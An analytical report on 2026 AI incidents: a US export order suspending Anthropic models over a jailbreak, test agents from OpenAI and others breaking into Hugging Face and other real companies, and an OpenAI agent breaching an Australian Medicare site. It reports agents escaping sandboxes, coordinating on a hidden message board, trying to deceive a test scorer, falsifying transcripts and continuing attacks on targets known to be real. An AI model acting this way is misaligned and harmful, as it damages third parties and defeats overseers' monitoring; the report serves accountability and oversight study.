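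David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". According to Politico, Amodei argued in several calls that the jailbreak was narrow, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. Anthropic did choose not to withdraw the model. Saying that it refused to fix the jailbreak is less fair, because the fix that officials eventually accepted took more than two weeks and no one could have built it in 90 minutes.

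Trump approved the decision to cut off access, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter.

### How an export control reached people in the United States

Export controls cover goods that cross a border and also "technology", roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If a Canadian engineer in Seattle on a work visa reads controlled chip designs, her American employer has exported them to Canada. The rule doesn't apply to citizens or lawful permanent residents.

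Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In this one, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He cited a regulation meant to keep American products from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. He also cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies. An expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used that power.

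The weak point is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might be controlling:

- **The weights.** They fit the law best, because anyone who has them can run the model. But ordinary users never receive them, so this control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
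- **Particular answers.** Instructions for breaking into a system might count as controlled technology. That could justify blocking those answers, but hardly a ban on asking Fable 5 to correct an essay.
- **Any use of the model.** The order needed this reading to cover everyone it covered, and it has the least support in earlier practice.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department's earlier advice that renting computing capacity was not an export also covered the remote use of software. Congress had not yet passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would change that. The government could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds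 this unconvincing. The deemed-export rule exempts the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can reconstruct some of the source code from it.

The military intelligence rule names particular adversaries, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons. No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the order isn't neutral.

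The ban on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality and the order took effect at once. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka argues that the damage would have been much smaller if Anthropic had collected its users' nationalities. That may be true for direct subscribers, but collecting nationalities would have helped much less with companies that build Fable 5 into their own software, a problem that Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes. Suppose the clerk who uses the insurer's claims program is a Canadian on a work visa. Amazon knows the software firm and the software firm knows the insurer, but only the insurer knows her nationality. Anthropic would have needed every company in between to provide reliable information about every user's nationality within hours.

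### The dispute over severity

Amazon's prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Security teams write such code to confirm that a flaw is real and that a fix works, but attackers can build on it too. Sacks said the jailbreak gave the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too.

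Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish the basis for that suspicion. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks. Evidence of such use would greatly strengthen the officials' case, but they have not made any public.

Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. It didn't mention the demonstration code, which appears in its fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June. By then Anthropic had given the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities. Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese model, so an order to Anthropic could not keep it from China's intelligence services. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the demonstration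 could produce the code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

Moussouris reached a similar conclusion after reading Amazon's report. She judged that the prompts were requests that defenders need to make, and she called the order misguided. Her seat on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee gives her relevant standing, but Anthropic chose her to read the report. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop, they wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. By Moussouris's account, the colleagues who signed with her had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence about the models in general than about this jailbreak.

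Anthropic's comparison is the best public evidence about the jailbreak, and anyone with the report could repeat the comparison. It shows that what Amazon got from Fable 5 was not exceptional. It can't by itself rule out that someone more skilled could have used the same technique to unlock abilities that only Mythos has. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, and officials have published no evidence that it did.

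The two sides also assessed the risk differently. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the level that Mythos had set. If the risk is judged by what a model could do without safeguards, any flaw in them is alarming. Anthropic judged it by what the model had actually produced when the safeguards failed.

### How the models came back

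Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend and met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. The first relief came on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and to their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use it, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time.

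The model with fewer safeguards returned before Fable 5. This makes sense if the government trusted a list of known users more than it trusted classifiers. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its return depended on officials accepting its safeguards.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and that the rest yield too little detail to help an attacker. Anthropic's own figure covers only this technique, not jailbreaks in general, and the company did not publish the number of attempts or how much it varied the prompts. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, though monitoring might catch them first.

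Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". In a post quoted by the Miami Herald, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

Blocked requests still went to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just reported could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the repair did little to keep this ability from attackers and mainly restored officials' confidence in Fable 5's safeguards. The classifier also stops more of ordinary users' harmless coding and debugging requests. Within days of the return, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

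Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In his letter he listed three commitments from Anthropic: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on release standards, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic gave a more specific account, saying it had promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

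Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave users abilities that they couldn't get from existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to turn into a real attack, or was easy to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored close to zero on the first measure. Anthropic had just lost its main product over that finding, so it naturally preferred such a scale. The scale would still have let both sides argue about specific criteria instead of how much they trusted each other.

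Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. It was working on Amazon Bedrock the same day, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Vercel, which resells access to many developers' models, also restored it that day and told customers that only the classifiers had changed (Zheng, *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, 2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* says only that access through Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry followed soon after.

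The government decided the model could return, and Anthropic decided when to offer it through each host. AWS still had to make it available on Bedrock, while Microsoft had less to do because Anthropic runs Claude on Foundry. No account describes a host withholding the model or setting its own conditions, even though Amazon's warning had led to the order.

### Whether the order was justified

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues for acting first and settling the technical merits later. On the evening of 12 June this was reasonable. Officials had a warning from a company that knew the model and stood to lose from its withdrawal. Fable 5 was open to the public, and Anthropic would not take it down while officials checked the warning. The government could reverse a mistaken shutdown within days, but nobody could recall stolen data or undo an attack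 on a hospital. A short pause would have been defensible even if the jailbreak later proved minor.

But the order went much further than pausing Fable 5 required. It also removed Mythos 5, whose users already had the model with fewer safeguards and so gained nothing from a way around Fable 5's. Officials may have had the dispute over the Glasswing list in mind, but that would have been a separate reason and needed its own explanation. The order also cut off allies. Al Carns, a British MP, said UK hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. For two weeks the order cut off Anthropic's foreign employees too, possibly including some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

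The reasoning behind the order is also hard to check. Lutnick named the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, but his letter contained no evidence for it. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked him what tests he had relied on, whether the department had held other models to the same standard, and who would decide when access returned (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

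Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. If Anthropic describes CAISI's opinion of the old safeguards correctly, that opinion is difficult to reconcile with an emergency. CAISI may have formed it only after the order, in which case officials acted before their own experts had finished their assessment. Kessler also said that no other department had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review.

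Some critics suspected the order was revenge for Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, while Sacks denied any connection. The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence for his denial. At officials' request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to approved customers, so officials' worry about powerful models extended beyond Anthropic's. But OpenAI complied, whereas Anthropic refused an informal demand and was then threatened with prosecution.

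The order was therefore defensible as an emergency measure on the first night, but its scope, process and length were arbitrary. An order that covered only Fable 5 and expired after a few days unless the department put its evidence in writing would have protected the public just as well on 12 June. Anthropic would then have known what it had to disprove or fix. Amodei had written that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, after third-party assessment and with protection against favouritism.

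The controls had no end date, and Anthropic got them lifted by negotiating. Some of the terms of its commitments remain undisclosed, according to Spencer Fane. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but he set no criteria for judging either and no appeal procedure. Kessler told the committee that developers who don't follow the voluntary testing arrangement now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal".

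## AI agents under test that broke into other organisations in 2026

Ten days after Claude Fable 5 returned, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts and distributes AI models and datasets for much of the industry. Nobody had asked them to attack it. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed that their models entered other companies' systems during tests involving an outside contractor.

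Developers test how well a model can hack so that they can decide which safeguards it needs. They give it practice targets inside a sandbox, a computing environment that should have no uncontrolled route to the internet, and switch off the classifiers that would normally block its attacks. If the sandbox fails, little else prevents the model from attacking other people's computers, whose owners usually don't know that a test is under way.

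### Who knew about the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026 while taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The security writer Schneier (2026) reported in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently related to cybersecurity tests.

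Each company held part of the evidence:

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Had records of what its agents were doing, but did not know of the attack | Detected the intrusion and cut off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Did not know that its agents were responsible | Announced the attack; knew that AI agents had carried it out, but not which model they used |
| 17 July | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | Received OpenAI's enquiry |
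| 19 July | Received an alert about its own systems and linked it to an ExploitGym run | Still did not know whose agents they were, as far as the public accounts show |
| 20 July | Found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere | Confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and reported that OpenAI's host name appeared in its own investigation |

Hugging Face noticed first because the agents were working on machines that it monitored for intruders. Its detection software uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the agents. By 16 July the company had closed the flaws, replaced the affected credentials, reported the attack to law enforcement and analysed a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

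OpenAI had fuller evidence but wasn't watching it closely enough. Its agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, often stating plainly what they intended to do. OpenAI's automated monitoring of this reasoning had focused more on models its staff used for coding than on research tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning exactly what to look for.

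The alert of 19 July concerned agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, not the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI treats this activity as separate from the events that led to that breach. It might have taken longer to discover its role in the breach if its agents had not also broken into its own systems. Even with the alert, it needed Hugging Face's help. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts, from OpenAI's talk at a security conference, that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because an attacker had used them.

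The two companies might have traced the attack to OpenAI on 17 July, three days sooner than they did, if Hugging Face had already found the OpenAI host name in its evidence and they had compared records. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the host name, or whether it recognised whose it was. But OpenAI was calling about its own data, and neither company had reason to suspect that the attack had come from OpenAI.

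OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was responsible and said its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the alert about OpenAI's own systems, but the statement could easily have misled readers into thinking that OpenAI had also traced the Hugging Face attack without help.

### The warnings before July

OpenAI seems not to have known about the attack until 20 July, but some of its staff had known for weeks that agents were getting past their restrictions. In May agents began using an internal OpenAI service as an improvised message board, where they left notes for one another. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using it and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. That day agents also used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no link between this episode and the July attack.

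On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents' activity then overloaded the internal service, which failed on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, and they took it offline.

OpenAI reported a vulnerability to the service's maker, JFrog, on 6 July and resumed cybersecurity tests the next day. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from those tests. An internal team had seen the message board in use more than a month earlier, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood its significance. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports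 that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

After the attack, Hugging Face tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models, but the developers' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. OpenAI had turned off such safeguards for its own agents. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own machines. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders broader access to its models.

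### What outside investigators could check

Two reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped check its main findings. The other came from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the findings and the terms on which OpenAI gave the investigators access.

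Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 of free computing credits to analyse the material.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate copy of a model working on its own task. Most never found the message board, but about 1,200 used it, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Among 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack and were still there when it began, more than 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells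 to the public.

These figures are probably close to the truth for the period METR examined. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The investigators are less sure why the agents acted as they did. They could not read millions of words themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR found no case of it lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed one. About 7% of the agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts, though as far as METR could see, these were all obvious tests of the technique.

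The reports differ most clearly on motive. In July OpenAI said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get solutions to the test, and Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation. METR, however, found that the agents could already produce the answer to any of their tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says they had worked this out within four hours. They thought the automatic scorer might read their transcripts and reject answers they had not obtained in the approved way. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked in order to deceive it. METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to evade.

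OpenAI's August report still describes agents looking for "models, datasets, and solutions", so the two accounts overlap, and different agents may have wanted different things. The remedy depends on what they wanted. A developer could stop agents from searching for answers by storing the answers out of reach, but that would not have stopped agents that already had the answers and wanted to hide how they got them. The test's designers also estimate that no one could complete 30 to 40% of the tasks as instructed, and many of the agents had received such tasks.

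OpenAI also corrected its first description of the more capable of the two models. On 21 July it called the model "pre-release", which suggested that it would be released to customers. On 28 July it said the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. In August, OpenAI had still not published the prompt it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR reports, however, that the instructions clearly limited each agent to the intended flaw in its practice target.

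METR could not require OpenAI to provide evidence, only ask for it, and had no direct access to OpenAI's systems or to the research model. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The researchers also admit that they weighed the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in.

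The larger restriction was on subject and dates. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May, the alert of 19 July and OpenAI's response to either. METR also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the damage, and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Much of the public account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR has argued for wider inquiries that would also trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expects these inquiries could take weeks or months.

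### One contractor's tests for several developers

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to begin reviewing its records of 141,006 test runs on 23 July. Anthropic found signs that Claude had reached the internet and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified breaches of three organisations. It told the organisations and the contractor involved on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

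The contractor, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv called Irregular, supplied the environments in which Claude had to break into fictional companies. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic says this came from "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and that neither company had noticed it before the review.

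Irregular gave one fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address, and in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems and gave it access to a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped on its own after concluding that the company was real.

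None of the victims had contacted Anthropic. The two that it had reached by 30 July had not detected the activity, and it was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic knew before the victims did, the reverse of what happened with Hugging Face. It took three days, including a weekend, to pass on what it had found. Stopping the tests on 23 July prevented further attacks, but only the victims could replace stolen credentials or check for other damage, so they would have benefited from being told on Friday.

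Anthropic's first search also missed an incident. *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 from January 2026 collected credentials from real systems. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same contractor. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic has notified all the affected parties.

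Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another company's network during a test with Irregular and changed some of the company's internal systems, according to a person quoted by Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Google was the last developer to come forward. It confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, according to a press report quoted by Willison (2026). It is unclear when Meta and Google found out, or who told the affected companies.

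The same contractor therefore served all three developers. It also served OpenAI, which on 4 August reported an incident in a third-party test, separate from the Hugging Face attack, according to ComplexDiscovery. Press reports often group "the OpenAI incident" with the others, and this overlap has caused some confusion. OpenAI ran the ExploitGym tests itself, and its agents had to break out of the sandbox, whereas the connection was already open in Irregular's environments.

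Irregular was the only party likely to know which developers had used the faulty environment. Anthropic told it about the problem by 27 July at the latest. Irregular could then have warned its other customers, who could have searched their transcripts and alerted any victims. It may have warned them privately. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it waited to comment publicly until "all relevant customers" had commented, out of respect for their own processes. A contractor that depends on a few large developers has an obvious reason to let them speak first, but waiting does not help victims who have not yet been identified.

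The Record pointed out that Irregular's post did not give the total number of incidents. Anthropic's original three victims, Google's three and Meta's one would make seven, or fewer if several developers' models attacked the same company. Such overlap is possible because Irregular attributes all the disclosures to "a single evaluation scenario". But Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The companies may be using "scenario" differently, Irregular for a shared technical set-up and Anthropic for the story it gave to Claude. Until one of them explains, outsiders can't tell how much of Irregular's work the fault affected.

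### The UK institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests in July and reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5. According to ComplexDiscovery, the institute said that the attempts failed, it found no resulting harm outside the tests, and no model escaped its sandbox.

About 8% of the institute's runs included at least one unsanctioned action. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. These rates are not directly comparable, because the institute also counted failed attempts, while Anthropic looked for cases where Claude reached the internet and broke into a real system. A developer that counts only successful breaches could miss a model that keeps attempting them but is well contained.

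The institute's position also differed from that of a contractor. It operated the system, decided which actions counted as unsanctioned and published the result, although the model belonged to Anthropic. Anthropic planned to review the transcripts, so the developer would be examining an incident at the evaluator. The institute had no commercial customer whose announcement it had to wait for, but it was reporting on its own precautions. If an attempt had succeeded, a government body would have been operating the agent that broke into someone else's network, and would have had to notify the victim while other parts of the same government decided whether anyone had broken the law.

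### How the parties assigned blame

The developers' contracts with Irregular do not seem to be public, so it is impossible to say who would have to pay for the damage under them. In public, Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes that statement, which was made to CNN. *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta told the BBC it was still investigating and would publish more once it had established the facts.

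Anthropic accepted more of the responsibility. It said that both companies could have checked for internet access beforehand and read the logs more carefully, and that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This position is more convincing than Meta's, because the developer chose the contractor, supplied a model without its usual safeguards, and could have tested the sandbox with a harmless program first, even if the contractor left the connection open.

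Anthropic distinguished its case from OpenAI's, describing its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. Claude hadn't broken out of anything, and Anthropic had wrongly told it that the internet was unavailable. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) similarly distinguishes the configuration errors at Anthropic and Meta from the case of the OpenAI agent that found its own way out. The distinction is sound for the escape but weaker for what followed, because in all four runs Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. Anthropic also called its review "proactive", though OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it.

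OpenAI attributed the attack on Hugging Face to its own models and controls, not to a contractor. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the agents' actions "misaligned" with their tasks, and stressed that the behaviour was unintended and that the safeguards on OpenAI's products would have caught it. That may reassure customers, but OpenAI had chosen to run the models that attacked Hugging Face without those safeguards.

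Schneier asked why the authorities had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the attack with the Morris worm, a program that a student released in 1988 and that spread much further than he had planned. The comparison is imperfect because the student released his program deliberately, whereas OpenAI believed that its agents were confined. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI had the intent the law requires. The warnings of May and June would strengthen that argument, but they look more like evidence of carelessness. They would better support a civil claim for negligence, which any of the victims might bring without a contract with OpenAI.

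### Who could order the tests to stop

Whoever ran the tests had technical control over the agents. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it could not stop them running, and until 20 July it didn't know whom to ask to stop them. METR could not halt anything either. No public account describes a government ordering any of the pauses that followed, even though the Commerce Department had forced Fable 5 offline a month earlier over a jailbreak that had led to no known break-in.

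OpenAI stopped its active ExploitGym runs and blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models and locked away the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model at the centre of the attack and models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family. Although OpenAI owned the models and controlled the machines, it needed nine days to be sure it had switched everything off.

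Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests before it had confirmed any breach. It also temporarily suspended AI training, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Outside contractors must now meet Anthropic's requirements before running its unreleased models without safeguards. Irregular had fixed its environment before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July. Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred. These terms are broader than those OpenAI gave, at least in the dates they cover.

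The most important change to authority inside OpenAI is a new rule on doubtful alerts. If safety, security and research staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, if the June alert had counted as serious, the on-call staff who let the run continue would have been expected to pause it unless they could establish that the alert was false. OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

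OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause a run, isolate systems and approve a restart after an incident, and who coordinates notice to affected parties. It promises to notify those parties only "where appropriate". Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security.

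## The Australian Medicare breach and notice to foreign governments

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its older records for similar incidents. It found that in June 2026 an agent had reached non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew this by 12 August and told Australia on 10 September by e-mailing a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public.

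Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had not noticed the breach, whereas Hugging Face had detected its own intruder. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed with a parliamentary committee that the breach might never have been discovered without the e-mail. Australia had no mandatory reporting scheme for AI incidents, so OpenAI alone decided when to tell the agency and whom to contact.

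### From the breach to the e-mail

The agent, an internal one without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on almost 100 pages of government e-mails and text messages, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare site. OpenAI explained in its notice that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

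The dates in most press reports, 18 June and 10 September, are 84 days apart. The first is an American date and the second an Australian one, however, and by Australian clocks the breach happened early on 19 June, 83 days before the notice. The documents show where the time went:

| Period (Australian time) | Length | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days | Live monitoring of the agent |
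| Internal record to e-mail, 10 September | At least 29 days | A decision to send a warning sooner |
| E-mail to first reading, 11 September | About 36 hours | A better address, or more frequent checks of the mailbox |
| First reading to the site's closure, 15 September | Four days | Faster checks by Services Australia |
| Closure to notice to the prime minister's office, 19 September | Four days | Clearer rules on whom the agency must tell |

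A law requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have removed nearly all of the 29 days between discovery and notice, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. OpenAI could have shortened that earlier period only by monitoring its agents more closely in June.

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company's review covered 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes), with AI models flagging material for people to examine. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on the work and using about 7,000 dedicated chips. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

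The size of the review fairly explains why OpenAI found a June breach only in August, but not the 29 days that passed after it was found. A later case suggests how much live monitoring helps. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the committee that an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that this had let OpenAI alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

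### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Kwon repeated the apology at the hearing on 6 October. He said staff had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the affected organisations. He also said they had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical staff to tell, so they did not inform any minister. Kwon said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

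His account describes a delay rather than concealment. The e-mail disclosed that an OpenAI model had got into the server, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But OpenAI presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", the usual subject of messages to that mailbox. Such reports normally come from outsiders who have found a weakness but not used it, so a busy official could easily have missed that OpenAI's agent had already got in.

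OpenAI had a more senior contact in Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who met its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September, after OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then. If he did, he didn't use the meeting to tell the government, which would have been the simplest way. If he didn't know, OpenAI's staff had still not told him about a breach of a foreign government's system weeks after recording it.

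Australian ministers criticised the delay and the choice of mailbox. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told Altman of his "extreme concern". Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident notices must be timely, complete and correctly addressed, and that OpenAI's was not. Albanese also called the incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy, which fits the evidence so far.

Services Australia and its minister were also slow. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, that afternoon. The national AI Safety Institute did not hear until 19 September. A member of the minister's staff had suggested briefing it the following Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

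### What Australia has decided

On 24 September the government announced a rapid review. The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked for advice on who should report AI incidents, at what threshold and through which channel, and on whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November but did not release its findings. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the reviewers blamed the 83 days mainly on OpenAI's monitoring, its lawyers or its security staff.

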